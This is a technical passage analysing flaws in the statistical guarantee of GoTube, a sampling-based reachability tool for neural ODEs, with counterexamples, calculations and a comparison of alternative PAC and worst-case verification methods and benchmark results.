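The proof gets this inequality by substituting x and x* for the random pair, then applying the resulting bound to z as well. Neither step is valid. The model determines x*, and a random draw hits that exact state with probability zero. The statement about random pairs can therefore be true however fast the stretching factor changes around x*. The point z also lies slightly below the surface of the initial ball, while the samples all come from the surface.

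The pairs that matter are also very rare. With 16 state variables, the probability that two random states on the surface are within 0.1δ₀ of each other is about 10⁻¹⁶. The 99.5 percent quantile excludes the steepest 0.5 percent of pairs, which is about 5 × 10¹³ times the number of pairs that close. All of those close pairs could therefore exceed Δλ without affecting the estimate. Taking the maximum of m = 100 pairs for each observed value reduces the excluded share to 0.005 percent, which is still far larger than the share of close pairs.

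A model with three state variables shows the consequence. The initial ball has radius 1 and is centred at the origin. Every state stays where it is, except in a narrow cone where the model pushes states near the ball's surface outwards. The cone meets the surface in a round spot that covers one hundred-millionth of the surface's area. The push fades from the centre of the spot to zero at its edge. By time 1, the state that started at the spot's centre has moved from distance 1 to distance 1.3 from the origin, so the true maximum m* is 1.3.

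Suppose GoTube draws two million starting states, enough for a million pairs that share no states. In 98 percent of runs, none of the states is in the spot. Every measured stretching factor is then 1, and every quotient and Δλ are 0. The sample maximum is 1, so with μ = 1.1 the tube's radius is 1.1. Each cap has a radius of 0.1 and covers 0.25 percent of the surface. With two million caps, the coverage formula gives practically 100 percent, but the tube is large enough in at most 2 percent of runs.

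This model is extremely steep. The distance rises by 0.3 within 0.0002 of the edge of the spot, so the stretching factor must reach at least 1,500. The theorem allows this because it requires only a finite Lipschitz constant. A much gentler peak causes the same failure if the program estimates Δλ from separate pairs and does not use their distances for m̄. If the spot covers one ten-thousandth of the surface, a stretching factor of about 15 is enough. About 200 of a million separate pairs then touch the spot, so Δλ, which at 99 percent confidence is roughly the 780th largest quotient, is still 0. The coverage formula is satisfied after about 2,100 samples, and there is an 81 percent chance that all of them miss the spot.

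The closest published criticism concerns this step. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) classify GoTube as a method that inflates sampled trajectories using sensitivity estimates. They note that sampled estimates of Lipschitz constants are "generally not guaranteed to be valid upper bounds", but they do not go through GoTube's proof.

### What the conference version changed

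In the December 2021 version, Theorem 2 defines m* as the largest distance over the whole initial ball. In the conference version, Gruenbacher and colleagues define it as the largest distance over m points of the ball, and they restate Theorem 1 for m points in a cap. They do not explain the change. In Lemma 1, m is the number of pairs behind each observed maximum, so the lemma can support only a statement about a limited number of random draws. The new wording brings the theorems closer to such a statement.

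How much this weakens the theorem depends on how the m points are chosen, which the theorem doesn't specify. If it is meant to hold for every choice, it must hold for one that includes x*, so it is as strong as before and its proof has the same gap.

If the points are random, the theorem guarantees only that m further random trajectories will probably stay inside the tube. In the model with the smaller spot, the chance that any of 1,000 new trajectories starts in the spot is 1 in 100,000. A tube of radius 1.1 would therefore almost always contain all 1,000, even though containing every possible trajectory requires a radius of 1.3. This weaker guarantee no longer covers all trajectories, and it has a much simpler proof that needs no caps or stretching factors.

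The rest of the conference paper still makes the stronger claim. Its definition of the problem uses the maximum over the whole ball, and its discussion of the experiments describes the tube as including all executions at the stated confidence. Readers who rely on the abstract and the results would not notice that the theorem had changed.

### How many pairs the estimate needs

Even as a statement about random pairs, the quantile requires a minimum number of independent observed maxima. The full argument splits the allowed error twice, which leads to the minimum of 475,000 for a 99 percent tube. Theorem 1 on its own splits it only once, so its minimum is lower. With γ̂ = 1 − √(1 − γ), the lowered curve F_L can reach the required level only if the margin ε is no larger than γ̂. Solving for n gives

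n ≥ ln(1/γ̂) / (2γ̂²).

For γ = 0.01, γ̂ is 0.0050126, the logarithm is 5.296 and the denominator is 0.00005025, so n must be at least about 105,400. The middle column of the table gives this minimum for other confidence levels, assuming a perfect fit between the extreme value curve and the data:

| Confidence in one cap | Maxima needed under Theorem 1 | Maxima needed if Δλ is the largest one observed |
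|---|---|---|
| 90% | 564 | 57 |
| 95% | 2,867 | 144 |
| 99% | about 105,400 | 1,054 |
| 99.998% | about 58 billion | about 1.15 million |

The last row corresponds to the error probability of 0.00002 that a joint confidence of 99 percent over 500 time points requires.

The 20,000 samples of the Dubins car run yield only 10,000 separate pairs, less than a tenth of even the lower minimum. Solving the formula for the confidence shows that 10,000 independent maxima support at most 97.1 percent for one cap and, after the second split, at most 94.3 percent for the tube. The published tube may well be large enough, but 20,000 samples are too few for the proof to justify 99 percent confidence.

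This shortage is easy to fix, because the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality bounds the whole distribution curve at once and GoTube needs only one point on it. If Δλ is the largest of n independent maxima, the probability that it falls below the level-q quantile is at most qⁿ. Setting q = √(1 − γ) and requiring qⁿ ≤ γ̂ gives the right-hand column. By this rule, the Dubins run had enough samples to estimate the quantile. With this fix, the statement about random pairs needs fewer samples, but it is still not a statement about x*.

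### Why the caps' sizes do not give the chance of covering the maximiser

The coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_N), is correct if all caps have the same radius, fixed in advance. Each cap then covers the same fraction p of the surface, and the probability that none of the caps around N independent samples contains x* is (1 − p)ᴺ.

GoTube's caps are largest around samples whose trajectories end near the centre. These samples tend to be far from x*, but the formula still counts the full area of their caps.

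The following linear model with 16 state variables isolates this error:

dx₁/dt = 0 and dxᵢ/dt = −20xᵢ for i = 2, …, 16.

The initial ball has radius 1 and is centred at the origin. By time 1, the first coordinate is unchanged and the other fifteen have shrunk by a factor of almost 500 million. The final distance from the centre is therefore practically |x₁|. It is largest at the two poles, where x₁ = ±1, so m* = 1. The stretching factor is exactly 1 everywhere and Δλ is 0. The Lipschitz constants have no estimation error, and every cap is valid.

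With μ = 1.1, the tube is large enough if some sample has |x₁| ≥ 1/1.1 = 0.909. This is rare, because the squares of the 16 coordinates add up to 1 and a typical coordinate is only about 0.25. The share of the surface that qualifies is

I(1 − 1/1.1²; 15/2, ½) = 4.35 × 10⁻⁷,

where I is again the regularised incomplete beta function. With 20,000 samples, the probability that at least one qualifies is about 0.9 percent.

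The coverage formula gives a completely different answer. In a typical run the sample maximum is about 0.83, so μm̄ is about 0.915. A sample with x₁ = 0 gets a cap of radius 0.915, which covers 0.7 percent of the surface. The average over all samples is 0.14 percent, and 20,000 such factors reduce the calculated probability of a miss to around 10⁻¹². The formula would have reached its target before the 10,000th sample. This Python program repeats the calculation:

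```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.special import betainc

x = np.random.randn(20000, 16)
d = abs(x[:, 0]) / np.linalg.norm(x, axis=1)    # final distances
r = 1.1 * d.max() - d                           # cap radii
p = 0.5 * betainc(7.5, 0.5, r**2 * (1 - r**2 / 4))
print(1.1 * d.max())     # radius of the tube; it should be at least 1
print(np.prod(1 - p))    # chance of a miss according to the formula
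print(1 - (1 - betainc(7.5, 0.5, 1 - 1 / 1.1**2))**20000)    # true chance of success
```

In such a run, no cap contains either pole, because each sample is at least 1 − |x₁| from the nearer pole and its cap has a radius of only 0.915 − |x₁|. More than half of the coverage the formula counts comes from the 15 percent of samples with |x₁| below 0.05, which are the least useful for finding the maximum.

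Measuring the area that the caps cover together would not help either. Valid caps can cover only states with |x₁| ≤ 0.915, but these make up 99.99997 percent of the surface, so the caps could cover nearly all of it and still leave out both poles. For the same reason, fewer than one in three million trajectories that start on the surface end outside the tube, so simulating a few thousand new ones would almost never reveal the failure.

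The formula is sometimes too cautious. In the earlier two-variable model with dx₁/dt = x₁, it requires about 40 samples where 14 are enough. In a three-variable version of the shrinking model, it is slightly too optimistic, reaching 99.5 percent after roughly 50 samples when the true probability is about 99 percent. The error is large in 16 dimensions because states near the poles occupy very little of the surface.

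A larger tightness factor also helps. With μ = 1.5, the default in *stochastic_reachtube.py*, a single sample with |x₁| ≥ 0.667 makes the tube large enough, and about one in 290 samples qualifies. The formula then requires enough samples for this to happen in at least about 98 percent of runs. The danger is therefore greatest for tight tubes in many dimensions, where a sampled tube would be most attractive.

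The choice of distance also matters. In LRT-NG's fitted metric, this linear model expands uniformly, so the formula is correct but requires about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ samples.

### Whether SLR avoids the error

Gruenbacher and colleagues use the same product of cap shares in SLR, again for caps of different sizes. In the 16-variable model, SLR's gradient search would still produce a large enough tube. If SLR measured distance in the ordinary way, a climb from almost any starting state would end at one of the poles. The sample maximum would be 1 after the first climb, so SLR would compute the correct radius even though its probability was wrong.

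The gradient search fails on the model with the smaller spot, because the distance is constant outside the spot and the gradient there is zero. Interval arithmetic still gives each cap a valid radius, and no cap extends over the spot. But nearly all caps are far enough from it to have a radius of 0.1, so the formula reaches 99 percent after fewer than 1,900 samples. The probability that any of those samples falls in the spot is about 2 in 100,000. Guaranteed Lipschitz bounds therefore make the caps valid, but they do not ensure that the algorithm takes enough samples before it stops.

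### Multiplying the two probabilities

The proof's last step contains a smaller mistake. It multiplies the probability that a cap contains x* by the probability that the cap is valid, which assumes that a cap containing x* is as likely to be valid as any other cap. But a cap that is too large is more likely to contain x*, so caps that contain x* are invalid more often than caps in general. Adding the two error probabilities instead corrects this. For a 99 percent tube, each is 0.0050126 and their sum is 0.010025, so the confidence falls from 99 to 98.9975 percent, which makes no practical difference.

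### What the theorem still establishes

Read literally, Theorem 2 states only that for every γ there is some number of samples N for which Pr(μm̄ ≥ m*) ≥ 1 − γ. This is true, and it has a short proof that needs neither caps nor Δλ. The distance d is continuous, so the states with d ≥ m*/μ include a whole region of the surface around x*. If s is the share of the surface that they occupy, the probability that N samples all miss them is (1 − s)ᴺ, which tends to zero. It is enough to take

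N ≥ ln γ / ln(1 − s).

With unlimited samples, the sample maximum converges to the true one, so any μ above 1 eventually gives a large enough tube.

The value of s depends on the model and is unknown to the user. For γ = 0.01 and μ = 1.1, the formula gives 14 samples for the two-variable model and about 10.6 million for the 16-variable one. The model with the smaller spot needs more than 460 million. A correct stopping rule would have to distinguish these cases using the samples drawn so far, which GoTube's rule does not do. For the 16-variable model, it would stop after several thousand samples, less than a thousandth of the number required.

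Gruenbacher and colleagues also say the theorem shows that the algorithm finishes in finite time. This is right if the estimate of Δλ exists, because the cap radii never fall below a positive limit, so the coverage formula eventually reaches any target. But finishing does not show that the tube is large enough. Until someone repairs the argument, γ is best understood as a setting that controls how long GoTube searches. Lowering it usually makes the tube more reliable, but by an unknown amount.

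### What a repair would cost

For a valid worst-case guarantee, GoTube would need a guaranteed upper bound on the stretching factor and a coverage calculation that uses a single radius no larger than any cap's. SLR's limit N_max combines both. If SLR drew N_max samples and ignored the coverage formula until then, its confidence would be justified.

GoTube's appendix contains half of this repair. Its proof that the caps eventually contain x* replaces their individual radii with a common lower bound, r_bound. But the algorithm uses the individual radii to decide when to stop, so it stops earlier than the proof allows. The formula for r_bound also uses the stretching factor λ_x of an unspecified sample, but it would need the largest stretching factor on the surface for the bound to hold for every cap.

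Using a single radius requires many samples. In the 16-variable model, that radius cannot exceed 0.1, so the repaired calculation requires at least 4.6 × 10¹⁶ samples in the ordinary distance as well, about four billion times the 10.6 million that are enough. The repaired calculation has to allow for a narrow peak anywhere on the surface, although this model has none. For the model with the smaller spot, the stretching factor of at least 1,500 limits the radius to 0.00007, and the calculation requires more than four billion samples.

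Guaranteeing bounds on the stretching factor requires interval arithmetic, which adds computation. A user who knows a Lipschitz constant C for the model can avoid this by using Grönwall's factor e^(Ct), but the caps may then become tiny. For a model that has three state variables and C = 10 and leaves all distances unchanged, the calculation at time 1 requires roughly 900 billion samples with μ = 1.1 and γ = 0.01.

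Liu and colleagues build their guarantee on a known Lipschitz constant and the same exponential factor. They also prove that any method that uses only independently sampled endpoints needs a very large number of samples for some models. This second result does not apply directly to GoTube, which also records the sensitivity matrix at every sample. But those matrices would not reveal the spot either, because they are the same at every sampled state outside it.

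A less demanding option is to state the missing condition as an assumption. An engineer may be able to argue from the model's equations or physical knowledge that the stretching factor cannot change faster than some limit. If this limit replaces the estimated Δλ, the cap radii are valid as long as the assumption holds, and GoTube no longer needs to sample pairs. The coverage calculation still needs a single radius for all caps.

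## Other guarantees from the same sampled trajectories

A few hundred sampled trajectories are enough to show that a tube contains most reachable states, although GoTube's trajectories do not prove that it contains all of them. Statisticians call such a mass guarantee a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, and it has two parameters. The missed share ε is the largest fraction of trajectories that may leave the tube, under the distribution from which the tester draws starting states. The error probability β is the largest allowed chance that the guarantee is wrong.

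### Testing a finished tube

The simplest method is held-out testing. The tester fixes the tube, draws new starting states, simulates their trajectories and counts how many leave. If a share v of the distribution leaves the tube, each new trajectory stays inside with probability 1 − v, and all N of them stay inside with probability (1 − v)ᴺ. A tube that misses more than 1 percent therefore passes with probability below 0.99ᴺ. This is 0.01002 for N = 458 and 0.00992 for N = 459. So if 459 new trajectories all stay inside, the tester can state with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of the distribution leaves the tube. In general, the test needs

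N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

N does not depend on the number of state variables, because each trajectory contributes only a yes or a no. The test also needs no sensitivity matrices, so each trajectory takes less computation than in GoTube. Higher confidence requires few extra trajectories, as lowering β from 0.01 to one in a billion raises N only from 459 to 2,062. A smaller missed share requires many more. With β at 0.01, N is 4,603 for a share of 0.1 percent and 4.6 million for one in a million.

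A trajectory should count as a failure if it leaves the tube at any grid time. The guarantee then covers all grid times jointly, and 459 trajectories are enough whether the grid has 50 time points or 5,000. Testing each time point separately would give a much weaker guarantee. If a different 1 percent of trajectories leaves the tube at each of 50 times, half of all trajectories leave it at some point.

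The tester must not reuse the trajectories that built the tube, since those lie inside it by construction. If the tube fails and the user enlarges it, the next test needs new trajectories too. A few failures need not end the test, however. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, use a bound that holds for any number of failures. If k of M trajectories leave, the missed share is, with confidence 1 − β, at most the largest e for which

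Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(M, j) eʲ (1 − e)ᴹ⁻ʲ ≥ β.

The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures when the true share is e, and C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j trajectories out of M. One failure among 459 trajectories raises the bound from 1 percent to 1.44 percent. Certifying a 1 percent bound requires 662 trajectories if one fails and 838 if two fail.

Dietrich and colleagues tested a tube for a two-variable linear system in this way. They built it from 1,500 trajectories and tested it on another 1,500, of which 138 left the tube at some time. With β at one in a billion, the upper bound on the share of trajectories that leave the tube was 14.4 percent. At 99 percent confidence, the same count would give about 11 percent. The test correctly showed that the tube was poor.

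Whether a tube meets a mass guarantee can depend on the distribution of starting states. In the two-variable model dx₁/dt = x₁, dx₂/dt = 0, the tube from the failed 14-sample run misses the 1 percent standard by a wide margin if the starting states are drawn from the surface of the initial ball, but meets it if they are drawn from the whole ball. No mass guarantee covers an attacker who picks the worst starting state.

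Even a test on the surface can miss the extremes. In the 16-variable model on which GoTube's coverage formula fails, the tube of radius 0.915 leaves out only the states near the two poles, about 3 parts in 10 million of the surface. It therefore passes the 459-trajectory test more than 99.98 percent of the time, which is the correct result because far less than 1 percent of the distribution leaves the tube. A test would need about 17 million trajectories to have a 99 percent chance of including even one that leaves the tube.

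### Guarantees from the trajectories that shape the set

Held-out testing uses some trajectories only for checking. Scenario optimisation shapes the set and certifies it with the same trajectories. The user chooses a family of sets described by d adjustable parameters and finds the smallest member that contains all N sampled end states. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, give the standard theorem, which requires the problem to be convex in the parameters. If

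Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

then with probability at least 1 − β over the N samples, the resulting set misses at most a share ε of the distribution.

The theorem holds because at most d samples determine the solution of such a problem. Removing any of the others would not change the set, so they act much like test trajectories. Each additional parameter lets the set fit the particular samples more closely, so N has to grow to compensate.

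A ball centred on the central trajectory has only one parameter at each time, its radius, so the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which again gives 459 samples. In GoTube, a ball whose radius is the sample maximum m̄ therefore has a mass guarantee at a single time point, with no tightness factor and no caps. For the 20,000 samples of the Dubins car, the missed share would be at most 0.023 percent of the surface at 99 percent confidence. But the user has to fix the number of samples in advance, whereas GoTube's stopping rule depends on the samples themselves.

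A tube with 50 separately chosen radii has d = 50, so the theorem requires about 6,800 trajectories to guarantee a missed share of at most 1 percent over all the times together. Building the tube from fewer trajectories and testing it on 459 new ones may therefore take less computation.

Devonport and Arcak used scenario optimisation in 2020 to compute ellipsoidal and rectangular reachable sets. An ellipsoid with free centre and axes has n(n + 3)/2 parameters, so with ε and β both at 0.01, the method requires 1,157 samples for two state variables and about 18,200 for sixteen. The number of samples grows roughly with the square of the dimension, far more slowly than SLR's worst-case limit does.

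Curved or disconnected reachable sets may need shapes that are not convex in their parameters. A variant called "wait-and-judge" handles these by counting the samples whose removal would change the solution, but it has to solve the problem again for each sample. Dietrich and colleagues compared it with held-out testing in 2025, using 3,000 samples in total and β at one in a billion. The table gives their results for an even split between building and testing:

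| System | Held-out test: missed share, time | Wait-and-judge: missed share, time |
|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator, 2 variables | 1.8%, 10–15 seconds | 3.5%, 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables | 2.6%, 35–50 seconds | 5.1%, 5.5 hours |

The bound on the share that the set misses depends on how the samples are split between building the set and testing it. For the oscillator, using 2,990 samples to build the set and only 10 to test it gave a bound of 87 percent.

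### Rescaling a tube by conformal calibration

Conformal prediction starts with an existing tube and corrects its size. It gives each trajectory a score, for example by dividing the trajectory's distance from the centre by the tube's radius at each grid time and taking the largest result. A score of 1.2 means the tube would have to be 20 percent wider to contain that trajectory. The method then scores K newly simulated calibration trajectories, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and multiplies every radius by the score at rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate chosen beforehand and the brackets mean rounding up.

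The score of a new trajectory drawn from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 ranks among the scores, so the trajectory stays inside the rescaled tube with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration trajectories and α = 0.01, the rule gives the largest calibration score, and a new trajectory's score exceeds it with probability 1/100.

This probability is an average over calibration sets. The share of trajectories inside the tube varies from one set to another and, for continuous scores, follows a beta distribution. With 99 calibration trajectories, the probability that the tube misses more than 1 percent of trajectories is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 percent. A user who wants 99 percent confidence that a particular tube contains at least 99 percent of trajectories can take the largest of 459 scores, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just below 0.01. For a single scaling factor, conformal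 calibration, scenario optimisation and held-out testing therefore all require the same number of trajectories.

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, apply conformal calibration to systems they can simulate but whose equations they may not know. They train small neural networks to predict a trajectory from its starting state, compute an enclosure of the networks' outputs over all starting states, and enlarge it by a box that covers the prediction errors. The conformal score is the largest scaled error over all variables and time steps, so the guarantee covers a whole trajectory at once. The box in the earlier version, *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), was centred on zero error and parallel to the coordinate axes. The 2025 method makes the box smaller by centring it on the average error and aligning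 it with the directions in which the errors vary most.

For a quadcopter with 12 variables, they aimed for 99.99 percent coverage and used 20,000 calibration trajectories. Under their rule, the threshold is then the largest error score. As before, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and coverage may be below 99.99 percent for up to 14 percent of them.

The method also allows for a difference between the simulator and the real system. The user specifies a limit τ on the total variation between the simulated and real distributions of error scores, which is the most that any event's probability differs between them. The method then sets the threshold for a coverage of 1 − α + τ in simulation. For a powertrain with 27 variables and 4,000 time steps, the target was 95 percent and τ was 4 percent, so the threshold had to cover about 99 percent of simulated trajectories. The user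 cannot confirm τ from the calibration data, which come only from the simulator.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, instead certify a neural network's approximation of the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which a collision is unavoidable. They sample states outside the learned tube, simulate the learned controller from each and count the collisions. For three cars with nine state variables in total, 731 of 3,684,118 samples were unsafe. They conclude with 90 percent confidence that at least 99.979 percent of the states outside the learned tube are safe.

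They derive this bound from both scenario optimisation and conformal prediction, and argue that the two methods are equivalent. But their conformal proof sets the error rate to (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the observed number of unsafe samples. Dietrich and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that this is invalid because the error rate must not depend on the data. Their correction divides β among all K + 1 possible counts, which loosens the bound. In their tests with 1,500 trajectories, the average missed share was 2.26 percent for held-out testing and 2.80 percent for corrected conformal prediction. With 15,000 trajectories, the shares were 0.73 and 0.84 percent.

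Lin and Bansal's figure of 99.979 percent still holds despite this criticism, but it needs a different proof. Their final formula is the same as the held-out bound, which is valid for any observed count as long as the set was fixed before sampling.

For PAC guarantees, Dietrich and colleagues recommend held-out testing when a set already exists and scenario optimisation when the samples also have to determine the set. They see conformal prediction mainly as a way to improve a poor initial estimate. Simulating new trajectories of a deterministic neural ODE usually takes little compute, so held-out testing is the natural choice.

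### Learning the shape with a diffusion model

Balls and ellipsoids fit a reachable set badly if it is thin and folded. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, learn the shape from data. They train a diffusion model, a network that removes artificial noise, on states from simulated trajectories. To decide whether a state is reachable at a given time, they add a little noise to it and measure the network's error in predicting that noise. The error tends to be low for states like those in the training data and high for others. The predicted reachable set contains the states whose error is below a threshold.

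The "Learn Then Test" procedure sets the threshold from separate calibration trajectories. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the set misses more than a share α of reachable states. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the test rejects this hypothesis. If each of the K time steps is allowed an error probability of δ/K, the union bound guarantees that the missed share is at most α at every time step, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data.

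This guarantee applies to the states at each time separately, not to whole trajectories. In the experiment with the Duffing oscillator, α was 0.1 percent and there were 300 time steps, so the guarantee allows up to 30 percent of trajectories to leave the predicted set at some time.

The team used α = 0.1 percent and δ = 0.2 throughout and measured these miss rates on separate test data:

| System | State variables | Measured miss rate |
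|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 0.08% |
| Quadrotor, position and altitude at the final time | 2 of 6 | 0.091% |
| Gray-Scott chemical reaction on a grid | 8,192 | 0.008% |

They also repeated the calibration and test with 500 random splits of the data. The miss rate was below 0.1 percent in all 500 splits for the oscillator and in 491 for the Gray-Scott system, although the guarantee requires this in only 80 percent of cases.

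For the Gray-Scott system, the theorem does not seem to support the result. With 50 time steps, each step has an error probability of 0.004, and the test needs at least 5,519 calibration trajectories to reach that level, even with no misses. The experiment used only 2,000 of its 10,000 trajectories for calibration. The low miss rate is still good evidence about the average over time steps, but it does not establish the stated guarantee for every step.

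The miss rate does not measure how tight the set is. When Huang and colleagues reduced the oscillator's training data from a million trajectories to ten, the miss rate stayed at 0.08 percent because the calibration compensated for the worse model. But the set's overlap with the true set, the area of their intersection divided by that of their union, fell from 0.887 to 0.070.

The missed share also gives a bound on missed volume. If the missed share is at most α, the density of starting states is at least c₀ everywhere, and the flow multiplies volumes by at most J, then the missed volume is at most αJ/c₀. For the oscillator at time 30, this bound is 0.0022, compared with an initial area of 4. The missed region could still be a long, thin spike that reaches far outside the predicted set. Liu and colleagues stress that a set can miss very little probability and still be far from some reachable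 states.

### Padding the convex hull of the samples

Extending the guarantee from most starting states to all of them requires a limit on how far a trajectory can stray between samples. Suppose the starting states are uniform in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, the flow has Lipschitz constant L, and a tube misses a share ε of trajectories. Dietrich and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that a function with this Lipschitz constant can then exceed its limit by Lε^(1/n). For ε = 0.01, that is 0.1L with two state variables and 0.75L with sixteen. A ball of radius L around the central trajectory already contains every trajectory, so with sixteen state variables, passing the 459-trajectory test gives a bound for all starting states that is little or no tighter.

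A more direct method is to spread samples densely enough over the surface of the initial ball. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, simulate M starting states and take the convex hull of the end states, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. They then pad it by a distance η in every direction. Their theorem states that the padded hull contains the entire reachable set with probability at least

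1 − D(1 − q)ᴹ.

Here D is the number of balls of radius η/(2L) needed to cover the surface, and q is the smallest probability, over all points on the surface, that a sample lands within η/(2L) of the point.

The proof covers the surface with D balls of radius η/(2L). Each ball contains no sample with probability at most (1 − q)ᴹ, so by the union bound, the probability that at least one ball contains no sample is at most D(1 − q)ᴹ. If every ball contains a sample, every surface point is within η/L of a sample, and its trajectory ends within η of a sampled end state. The padded hull therefore contains the boundary of the reachable set and, because the hull is convex, everything inside that boundary. The method requires the boundary of the reachable set to come from the surface of the initial set, which is always true for a neural ODE's exact flow.

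In the two-variable linear model at time 1, L is e and the true maximum distance is 0.272. With padding of 0.027, covering the surface takes 63 balls, q is 0.0159, and 546 samples give 99 percent confidence. The padded hull has less than half the area of GoTube's disc at μ = 1.1 because it follows the ellipse. If the user has only an upper bound on L that is ten times the true value, about 6,900 samples are needed.

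Lew and colleagues applied the theorem to a two-variable system with a small neural-network controller. Sampling 1,400 points from the surface gave 99.99 percent confidence with L = 1 and padding of 0.02. This is the kind of worst-case guarantee that GoTube is meant to provide. Their proof works because L is known and the same distance applies to every sample. But the number of samples needed grows steeply with dimension, as it does for every worst-case method of this kind.

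The hull is also useful without padding. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020), by Lew and Pavone, notes that when the reachable set is convex, the hull of the samples always lies inside it. If the hull contains an unsafe state, the model is therefore unsafe, even if no sampled trajectory reached that state. When the reachable set is not convex, the hull may contain unreachable states. For example, a flow can bend a ball into a banana shape, and the hull fills in the bend. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) suggests splitting the sample space into regions and taking the union of their hulls, which takes more computation.

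### Learning how fast trajectories separate

If no Lipschitz constant is known, one can try to learn a bound from simulations. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, do this for cars and other systems in which a simulator supplies the continuous motion and a known graph specifies when the system switches modes. Their tool DryVR looks for numbers A and b such that two trajectories that start a distance r apart are never more than A·e^(bt)·r apart at time t. Taking logarithms turns this into a problem in the plane:

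ln(distance at time t / starting distance) ≤ bt + ln A.

Each simulated pair of trajectories gives one point for each time, and DryVR finds a straight line that lies above all the points. It can then enclose all trajectories from a ball of starting states in a tube by simulating the trajectory from the centre and multiplying the ball's radius by A·e^(bt) to get the tube's radius at time t. If the tube is too wide to reach a verdict, DryVR can split the initial set into smaller balls.

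Fan and colleagues report that 15 to 20 simulated trajectories typically gave a bound that held for nearly 100 percent of all simulations. They support this with a PAC theorem about randomly drawn trajectories. The tube is certain to contain every trajectory only if the learned bound is correct, as both they and the overview *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) state.

GoTube's estimate of Δλ has the same gap. In the two-variable linear model, distances grow by at most a factor of e by time 1, and they reach that factor only for pairs separated exactly along the first axis. The largest factor among 20 random pairs is typically about 0.1 percent too low, so a line that just touches the highest points is slightly wrong in almost every run. A small safety margin corrects the error in this model, but not in a model with a narrow region of rapid separation that all the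 simulations miss.

### Matching the method to the need

The following table includes Lagrangian reachability for comparison. "Most" always refers to the distribution from which the user samples.

| What the tube or set must contain | What the user must have or assume | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Every state, with certainty | The model's equation and a validated solver; a horizon short enough for the tube to stay narrow | Lagrangian reachability |
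| Every state, at a stated confidence | A proven Lipschitz constant for the flow; few state variables | Padded convex hull |
| Every state, if a learned bound is correct | A simulator; no undetected region of rapid separation | DryVR |
| Most whole trajectories, for a finished tube | New independent trajectories | Held-out testing |
| Most trajectories, with no separate test set | A convex problem with few parameters; a fixed number of samples | Scenario optimisation |
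| Most whole trajectories, after rescaling a tube | Separate calibration trajectories; an error rate fixed in advance | Conformal calibration |
| Most states at each time, for a folded or disconnected set | Many trajectories for training and thousands more for calibration | Diffusion model with Learn Then Test |

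## How tight the tubes are on benchmarks

In the GoTube paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues compare tube volumes on seven systems. GoTube's volume is the smallest or tied for smallest on five, and LRT-NG's is the smallest on the other two. Some volumes differ by a factor of several million, but in twelve dimensions that corresponds to a modest difference in width.

### The systems and the set-up

The systems, initial radii and horizons come from the LRT-NG paper of 2020:

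| System | State variables n | Initial radius | Horizon | LRT-NG's time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator | 2 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.01 |
| Robotarm | 4 | 0.005 | 40 | 0.01 |
| Dubins car | 3 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.00125 |
| Cardiac cell | 2 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.01 |
| CartPole with LTC controller | 12 | 0.0001 | 0.35 | 0.000001 |
| CartPole with CT-RNN controller | 12 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.00001 |

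The Brusselator models a chemical reaction, and the cardiac cell model describes the voltage across a heart cell's membrane. The two CartPole systems have 12 state variables because the controller adds eight neurons to the four variables of the cart and pole. The Dubins car's equation also depends on time, but LRT-NG leaves time out of the tube, so n is 3.

GoTube ran with μ = 1.1 on a workstation with 12 virtual CPU cores, 64 GB of memory and one GPU, with a one-hour limit per run. For the 2020 paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues used a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The volumes for the deterministic tools are the same in both papers, except LRT's volume on the Van der Pol oscillator, which is 3.7 × 10⁻³ in the 2020 paper and 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ in the GoTube paper. The later figure is probably a copying error, because it equals Flow*'s.

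The GoTube paper gives no results for two other systems in the 2020 paper, a cart-pole with a linear controller and a quadcopter with 17 state variables. Of the systems that LRT-NG, Flow* and CAPD could all finish, LRT-NG had its largest leads on these two.

### From volume to radius

The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the n-th power of its radius, so the ratio of two radii is the n-th root of the ratio of the volumes. On the 17-dimensional quadcopter, for example, CAPD's tube had 1.8 × 10²⁴ times the volume of LRT-NG's, so it was about 27 times as wide.

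With a tightness factor of μ = 1.1, a ball can be up to 10 percent wider than necessary. By the same conversion, this multiplies its volume by up to 1.21 in two dimensions, 3.1 in twelve and 4.6 in sixteen.

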